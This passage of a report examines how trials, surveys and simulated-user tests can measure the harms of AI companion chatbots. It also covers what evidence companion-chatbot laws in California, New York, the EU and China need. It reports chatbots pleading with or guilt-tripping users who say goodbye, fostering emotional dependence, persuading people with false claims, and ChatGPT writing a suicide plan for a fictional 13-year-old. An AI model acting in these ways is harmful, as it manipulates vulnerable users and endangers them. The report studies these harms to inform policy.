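| Month with a neutral chatbot | 50 | 57.5 | 7.5 |

The estimand is the *interaction*, the difference between the two persuasion effects:

(64.5 − 52) − (57.5 − 50) = 5 points.

The groups with neutral final conversations are necessary because a month of warm chats might change opinions by itself. Comparing only the two groups with persuasive final conversations would give a difference of 7 points and overstate the effect of the bond.

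A positive interaction could arise because people have become attached to the warm chatbot, or because a warm tone is persuasive even from an unfamiliar chatbot. To separate these explanations, the researchers could have half of each group hold the final conversation with their usual chatbot and the other half with a new one that has the same tone but a different name and no memory of earlier conversations. If attachment matters, the familiar warm chatbot should have a larger effect than the new warm one.

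A correlation between attachment at the end of the month and persuasion would not show that attachment makes people easier to persuade. Attachment at that point is a post-treatment variable, and people who become attached easily may also be easy to persuade.

### Why the interaction needs 16 times as many people

Suppose N people take part, and their ratings have a standard deviation of σ. To estimate the average persuasion effect, researchers compare the half who had a persuasive conversation with the half who did not. The standard error is

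√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The interaction uses four averages, each based on only a quarter of the people. Its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

The standard error of an interaction, meaning the difference in an effect between two equal-sized groups, is twice that of the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes four times as many people. Detecting one half as large takes 16 times as many people as detecting the average effect does, because the standard error has to halve again.

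The open conversation in the trial by Velez and colleagues had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations. A trial would need about 240 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, but about 3,900 to have the same chance of detecting an interaction half as large (0.18). If people's first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first ratings would reduce the 3,900 to about 1,400, which is fewer than Kirk and colleagues enrolled.

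However, an interaction of 0.18 would be large, with an effect of 0.45 for the warm chatbot and 0.27 for the neutral one. If the true effects were 0.39 and 0.33, the trial would need about 12,500 people to detect the difference, even after the adjustment. A null result from 1,400 people would therefore rule out only a large extra influence from the bond.

Researchers could recruit fewer people by having each person discuss several issues, with the chatbot arguing about some and staying neutral on others. Each person would then provide data for both conditions. But people might become suspicious after the first argument and resist the next one.

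### Testing persuasion on people who are attached

An unfamiliar chatbot that argues about the voting age is unlikely to hurt anyone. Testing a companion's influence is riskier because the researchers would be exploiting a person's trust in something they rely on for comfort. Even brief experiments can touch on painful experiences. After talking with a chatbot named Jessie for 15 minutes in the first farewell experiment, a participant wrote on Reddit that the experiment reminded them of an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide if they left.

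Creating the bond within the trial is safer than taking over someone's existing companion. Participants would know from the start that the chatbot is part of a study and will go away, though some would still be sad to lose it. The trial should use topics on which either answer is harmless, and the chatbot should not use guilt or threats. It should make only claims that the researchers have checked, since the most persuasive instructions in the 2025 experiments produced many false ones.

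Consent is harder to arrange. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, randomly warned some participants before an AI tried to persuade them, which helped them resist. A consent form that explains everything would probably do the same, so the trial would underestimate how easily an unsuspecting user can be influenced. Researchers could instead tell people that the chatbot may try to persuade them at some point during the month, without saying when or about what. Velez and colleagues' participants also knew that they might encounter persuasive information.

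After a persuasion experiment, researchers should tell participants what the chatbot was trying to do. DeepMind's manipulation studies used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. *Tailored to you* also debriefed people who had dropped out partway, and let participants have their data deleted. But explaining doesn't necessarily undo the persuasion. In the 2025 political experiments, researchers debriefed participants straight after their conversations, and more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. A better debriefing would present the strongest arguments for the other side, and researchers should check afterwards whether opinions have moved back.

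In experiments on people who already have a companion, removing a manipulative feature is easier to justify than adding one. If an app pleads with users when they say goodbye, researchers could turn off the pleading for a random half of them and compare how long the two groups stay, how well they sleep and whether they feel free to leave. Nobody would face a tactic the app wasn't already using, and the results would come from people who are attached to their companion.

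## What evidence a law or a company policy needs

Governments and companies have made rules about AI companions without waiting for trials like these. Most of the rules in force in December 2026 require companies to take steps such as showing a notice, but don't require anyone to check whether those steps help.

### The rules in December 2026

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Because this definition depends on what a chatbot can do, the law probably covers many general assistants as well as Replika. Companies must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users that includes referring them to a crisis line. They must also tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might think it was. At least every three hours, they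 must remind users they know are minors to take a break.

From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made and what their procedures are. The law limits the reports to this information, so they won't include the number of users or cover dependence. If one app makes 500 referrals among 100,000 users and another makes 1,000 among a million, the second will look worse in the published figures, although its rate is only a fifth as high. Even the rates would be hard to interpret, because an app with few referrals may have few suicidal users or may fail to detect them. Companies must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out that the law doesn't say which methods are suitable.

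New York's law took effect in November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) similarly requires companies to detect suicidal users and refer them to help. Its *Notifications* (2025) requires companies to tell users of any age that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. The law's list of sections, *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025), has no section on reporting. A bill in the same senate, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*, proposed banning particular features.

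The states also differ in who can enforce the rules. In New York, only the Attorney General can enforce them, and penalties can reach $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* notes that California also lets individuals sue. They would have to show that the company injured them by breaking the law. That is a claim about the effect on one person, Y(1) − Y(0). No trial can measure that effect, but a trial could make the claim more or less plausible.

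Neither SB 243 nor New York's law cites a study. Statutes seldom do, so this doesn't show that lawmakers ignored the research, but it leaves the choice of three hours unexplained.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is trying to collect better evidence. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm before and after release, according to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots*. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that he hoped the findings would help lawmakers whose debates focus on anecdotes and high-profile incidents. He expects to publish them in 2027, faster than the usual five years or so for such studies. In September 2026, CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported a broader investigation.

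According to the law firm Wiggin, the EU's AI Act bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A second ban covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities, such as those related to age or disability. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, both bans apply to effects as well as aims, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that the company intended to distort anyone's behaviour.

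A regulator would need evidence on each part of the ban to act against a companion that pressures users to stay when they say goodbye. An audit of the app's replies could show that it uses the technique, and an experiment like the one with Jessie could show that the technique changes behaviour. Significant harm would be much harder to show, because the most effective reply in that experiment kept people for only an extra 82 seconds. Researchers would have to measure how months of such goodbyes affect people's sleep or work.

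The European Commission's guidelines on the bans are not binding. They exempt "lawful persuasion" (Inside Privacy, *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). One of their examples of a banned system is a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative and causes scams (DLA Piper, 2025). That is a much easier case than a companion that gradually makes its user dependent on it.

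The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires companies to always assess their most advanced models for four risks, including harmful manipulation. They have to estimate how likely and severe each risk is, and add safeguards until it is acceptable. EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) quotes the definition of manipulation, which refers to "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". A company could probably meet the requirement on manipulation by testing political persuasion, without studying whether its chatbot talks lonely people out of seeing their friends.

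China's rules address dependence most directly. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026. They prohibit companies from inducing emotional dependence, damaging users' real relationships or obstructing users who want to leave a conversation. Companies must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how long people use the service, their ages and how the company handles emergencies, but the listed contents don't include whether users become dependent.

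Companies must also show reminders to users who seem excessively dependent, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if someone's life is in danger. Both duties rely on classifiers, which have trouble with rare cases. Contacting a guardian by mistake does far more harm than showing an unnecessary reminder, so companies need a much more accurate classifier for emergencies.

Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists emotional dependence among the risks that had become prominent before the measures. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) mentions a survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people. The article doesn't say that the regulators relied on this survey. A one-off survey like this can't show whether AI put these children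 off talking to people.

China's reminders appear after two hours of continuous use, and those in California and New York after three. Few users may ever see them. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026), a paper from the European Policy Centre, a think tank in Brussels, reports that the average Character.AI user spends 93 minutes a day on the app. Someone who spent all 93 minutes in one sitting would still not reach the two-hour limit.

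### What companies decided for themselves

In October 2025, in the post that contained its 0.15% estimate, OpenAI announced it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations and scored it as 97% compliant with the company's standards for handling emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. That is a large improvement in what the model writes, but it doesn't show that fewer people became dependent.

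Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets thresholds at which a model's abilities call for extra safeguards. The manipulation threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. The company's experiments on investing and public policy are relevant because they measure what people do after talking to a model. Someone still has to judge whether an effect on how people invest a small bonus would carry over to their pensions. And because the threshold concerns severe, large-scale harm, a companion could isolate some of its users and still be well below it.

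In late 2025, Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then removed such chat for them altogether. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons for the decision, not a research trial.

### Testing a chatbot on invented users

A company can't ethically test a new model on suicidal teenagers, so it uses fictional ones. In the simplest method, testers write a script of messages, perhaps from a user who increasingly insists that nobody else understands her, and send the same messages to every model. They grade the replies against written criteria. The comparison is fair, but the messages don't change in response to the replies, so if a model asks the user about her friends, her next message won't answer the question.

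Testers can instead have a second language model play the user. They give it a history and a mood, and it responds to the chatbot's messages. A clinician or a third model then grades the conversation. Because the conversation varies each time, testers have to run each scenario many times. Goutbeek describes such a test by MIT researchers, who used real cases to simulate crises such as psychosis and anorexia. They counted how often each model's replies improved or worsened the crisis.

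Human testers can also pose as users. When researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, set up accounts for invented 13-year-olds, ChatGPT told them within two minutes how to self-harm. After 65 minutes it produced a detailed suicide plan, which a test of single replies would have missed. In October 2026, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed tests in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

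Small tests are better at showing that a failure can happen than at showing how often it does. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, Brinsa describes a test in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning about their child's high-risk conversations. With only four accounts, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%, but two missed warnings are enough to show that parents can't rely on being warned.

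A perfect test record can also be misleading. If a model passes all of n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After 1,000 passes, that is about 0.3%. If people have 100,000 similar conversations with the model each week, up to about 300 could go wrong.

All of these tests measure the model's replies, not their effects on people. In a simulated crisis, the user is also a model, so an improvement means only that one model wrote calmer text in response to another.

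Some decisions depend only on what a chatbot says. Lawmakers and companies don't need a trial to know that a chatbot shouldn't write a suicide plan for a 13-year-old. But testing individual replies can miss dependence, which can develop from hundreds of replies that would each pass a safety test.

Goutbeek proposes independent testing of AI companions, modeled on Euro NCAP, which publishes crash-test ratings for new cars. This would be useful because companies currently choose and grade most of their own tests. But crash tests work because engineers know how the forces on a dummy relate to injuries in a person, and nobody has established how results from simulated users relate to harm in real users.

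Researchers could start by testing simulated users on the five chatbot versions that Kirk and colleagues gave to real people, and checking whether the scores predict those people's attachment. Attachment in that trial peaked at moderate warmth, so a test that deducted points for every increase in warmth would rank some of the versions incorrectly.

### Matching the decision to the design

The evidence a decision needs depends on what the decision would change and how much a mistake would cost.

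| Decision | Estimand | Suitable design | Main remaining weakness | Cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rule | Effect of regular "not a human" notices, compared with none, on current users' dependence over several months | Test on a live service, with surveys | Users may stop reading the notices | Low: a useless notice, or distress for a few users |
| Break reminder | Effect of a reminder on sleep and later use, among people who reach the time limit | Live test that randomises people when they first reach the limit | People may carry on in another app | Low: annoyance, and a false sense that the problem is solved |
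| Ban on a feature | Effect of removing it on current users' dependence and relationships over several months | Live test or assigned-use trial of different versions, with surveys | Averages may hide severe harm to a few | Moderate: people lose something they like, or a harmful feature stays |
| Age limit | Effect of losing access, compared with keeping it, on people below the limit over a year | Staggered introduction, or a comparison of people just below and just above the limit | Many will lie about their age or switch apps | High: lost support, or continued harm at a vulnerable age |
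| Release decision | Difference between the new and old versions in harmful replies, then in users' dependence | Simulated users before release, then a long-term holdout | Slow harms appear only after release | High, because it affects every user, but the company can reverse it |

A disclosure rule needs the least evidence, because people have a good claim to know whether they are talking to a machine even if knowing makes them no less dependent. Trials would help mainly with details, such as whether repeating the notice every three hours does any good.

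Whether a test of a break reminder is feasible can depend on which users the effect is averaged over. Suppose 2% of users ever chat for three hours without a break, and the reminder improves their sleep by 0.2 standard deviations. Averaged over all users, the effect is 0.004 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about a million people in each group (16/0.004²). If the company randomises people only when they first reach three hours, it needs about 400 in each group (16/0.2²). Where the law requires a reminder at three hours, the company could still compare different wordings or add an earlier reminder for half the users.

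Existing trials come closest to informing a decision about whether to ban a single feature, because several of them randomised how the chatbot behaved. But they compared versions over only three or four weeks, mostly among people who hadn't chosen the chatbot. A regulator could ask a company to remove the feature for a random group of existing users before banning it for everyone.

Researchers can study an age limit after it takes effect by using a *regression discontinuity* design. Someone who turned 18 last month is probably much like someone who will turn 18 next month, but only the 18-year-old is allowed to use the app. If loneliness changes abruptly at the 18th birthday, the limit may be the reason. Other things also change at 18, so researchers should check for the same change in places without the limit. The result would apply only to people close to 18, while the debate is mostly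 about younger children.

### What we know about minors

Most of the trials enrolled only adults, although lawmakers worry most about children. By June 2026, at least seven US states had enacted restrictions on how chatbots interact with minors, according to MLex. In April, a US Senate committee unanimously backed a bill to keep children and teenagers off companion chatbots. The strictest part of China's measures applies to everyone under 18 (Sixth Tone, *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*, 2026).

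Much of the evidence about minors comes from surveys of chatbot use. *AI Chatbots and Mental Health*, published by the US Government Accountability Office in November 2026, reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025.

Some of the figures are easy to misread. Goutbeek cites a survey in which 19% of high school students reported that they or a friend had used AI as a romantic partner. If each student answered for themselves and five friends, all equally likely to have done so, a true rate of about 3.5% would produce the 19%.

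Adult trials can support some conclusions about minors. If a warmer chatbot makes adults sadder to say goodbye, it probably does the same to 15-year-olds, though the size of the effect could be very different. Null results are the least safe to apply to minors. Kirk and colleagues found no measurable difference in adults' social health between warm and cold chatbots after four weeks. But most adults already know how to make friends, and a 13-year-old who spends the evenings with an AI companion may be missing the chance to learn.

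Researchers could check whether effects are larger among the youngest adults, which would be a warning sign, but few trials are big enough for this. A trial with 200 participants under 25, split evenly between two versions, can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more in that group.

It would be wrong to give isolated 14-year-olds a romantic companion to see what happens. Several other studies would be acceptable, with consent from both the teenager and a parent:

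- Teenagers who already use a chatbot could get either the current version or one that researchers expect to be safer.
- Regular users could take a paid break of a week or two, with the safeguards that adult companion users would need.
- A company that has decided to remove a feature could remove it for a random half of its teenage users a month earlier.

Character.AI could have removed open-ended chat from teenagers in a random order in 2025. Every teenager was going to lose it, so a random order would have been no less fair than a single date, and it would have produced the first randomised evidence on withdrawing a companion from minors. The company would have needed to ask teenagers who lost access earlier and those who lost it later about their loneliness and sleep, both before and after the first group lost access.

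Requiring parental consent biases the sample, because teenagers who hide a chatbot relationship from their parents won't enrol, and they may have the most to lose. Ethics committees can sometimes waive the requirement for low-risk studies such as anonymous surveys, but they are unlikely to waive it for a trial that takes away a teenager's main source of comfort.

### Acting early or waiting

People who want rules now point to how severe the harm could be. MLex counts at least 20 wrongful death cases against AI companies in the US. A transcript can show what the chatbot wrote, but not whether the person would otherwise have lived.

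Trials will never settle whether chatbots raise the suicide rate. Roughly 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. To detect a 20% increase in that rate, a year-long trial would need nearly 3 million people in each group, and no ethics committee would allow researchers to wait and count the deaths. Requiring such a trial before restricting how chatbots respond to suicidal users would in effect block the restriction permanently.

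Goutbeek also argues that the EU should restrict advertising on AI products used for emotional support before companies come to depend on the income. A company that sells advertising gains from keeping people attached and talking, and OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would put advertising on ChatGPT's free tier. A regulator can act on this argument without knowing how harmful today's chatbots are, but it is a prediction about how companies will behave, and the trials don't test it.

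The case for waiting is that a wrong rule also hurts people. For example, a lonely teenager who loses a chatbot to a ban might not talk to a parent instead. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues that many bills copy ineffective measures from social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, which would not cut children off from useful tools.

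Companies may also respond to a rule by removing more features than it requires. Xinhua reports that the major Chinese platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao suspended their AI agent features around the time the measures took effect, though it doesn't give their reasons.

A simple calculation shows how the costs affect the evidence needed. Let p be the probability that a feature does more harm than good. Let H be the harm that a ban would prevent if the feature is harmful, and B the benefit that people would lose if it isn't. A ban is worthwhile on average if

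pH > (1 − p)B, or equivalently p > B / (B + H).

If H is nine times B, a 10% chance that the feature is harmful is enough to justify a ban. This might be true of guilt-tripping users who say goodbye, since few people would miss it. If B is three times H, the chance of harm has to exceed 75%. A ban on companions for all adults might be closer to this second case, because many users report that companions comfort them and the trials have not found large average harms.

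The formula treats the decision as final, but a government can also pass a rule that expires after two years unless lawmakers renew it. A temporary rule suits harms that trials can measure, such as loneliness, provided someone runs the trial before the rule expires. The rule should exempt approved research, because otherwise a ban would prevent anyone from finding out whether it was justified. Without any rule, though, companies have little reason to run the trial.

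Lawmakers had enough evidence to require companies to be honest about what a chatbot is and to make sure it responds safely to suicidal users. The evidence doesn't show whether a permanent ban on AI companions for 17-year-olds would do more good than harm.

### Who runs the studies, and how long the results last

Much of the best evidence depends on the companies that sell the chatbots, which choose what their researchers study and whether to release the results.

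The FTC can demand internal test results that outside researchers would never get, and China's regulators will receive data on users' ages and hours of use. Neither arrangement lets independent researchers check the analysis. A law could require large companies to host approved experiments and share anonymised results. Under such a law, outside academics would control publication, as they did in the Facebook and Instagram trials.

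Researchers can also lose access to data when a company fails. Brinsa writes that Character.AI is in bankruptcy and that a bidder has offered $10 million for a package including the app and its users' chat histories. Researchers might learn a lot from those chats, but the teenagers who wrote them didn't agree to a sale, and a new owner could refuse to share them.

European medical rules may also be an obstacle. According to Goutbeek, studying a chatbot's harms in a clinical setting would mean classifying it as a medical device, which blocks research that regulators need. This matters most for studies of patients, since researchers in the UK and US have already measured depression and anxiety in ordinary volunteers who used general chatbots. Clinical evidence is also limited in the US, where GAO reports that the Food and Drug Administration hasn't authorised any chatbot for mental health care.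 Some companies report their own randomised trials, but experts told GAO that more high-quality studies are needed.

*Preregistration* makes company studies easier to trust. Researchers publicly commit to a main outcome and analysis before they see the data, so nobody can switch to whichever result looks best. The apparent benefit of voice over text disappeared in the revised analysis, which shows how much such choices matter. A public register would also reveal trials that a company started and never reported. A regulator could refuse to consider any unregistered study.

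A rule should also not rest on a single trial. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports a four-week experiment with 12,365 French adults in which personal conversations with chatbots increased loneliness. In a far smaller trial, three weeks of Replika had no detectable effect. The difference might be due to the sample size, the chatbot, the country or chance. Repeating one trial with the other's chatbot would narrow down the possible causes.

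Replication is difficult when the chatbot keeps changing. Companies alter models, hidden instructions and memory features, sometimes without telling anyone, and may withdraw a model before researchers have published their results. Li and colleagues recommend repeated audits, a dated description of each version, and public notice of changes that affect safety. Without these, a regulator can't tell whether a trial from 2025 tested anything like the product people use now.

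An estimate of how many users are emotionally attached to ChatGPT may be out of date after the next update. A finding that people trust a chatbot more when it agrees with them is likely to last longer, because it depends partly on human psychology.

Researchers could test how well a result lasts by including the same old model in every new trial. An openly available model such as Llama 3.1 would suit this, since no company can withdraw the copies that researchers already have. If the old model has the same effect as before and the new one has a larger effect, the increase is probably due to the new model. If the old model's effect has also changed, people may be responding differently to chatbots in general, and regulators would need to review rules based on the earlier trials.
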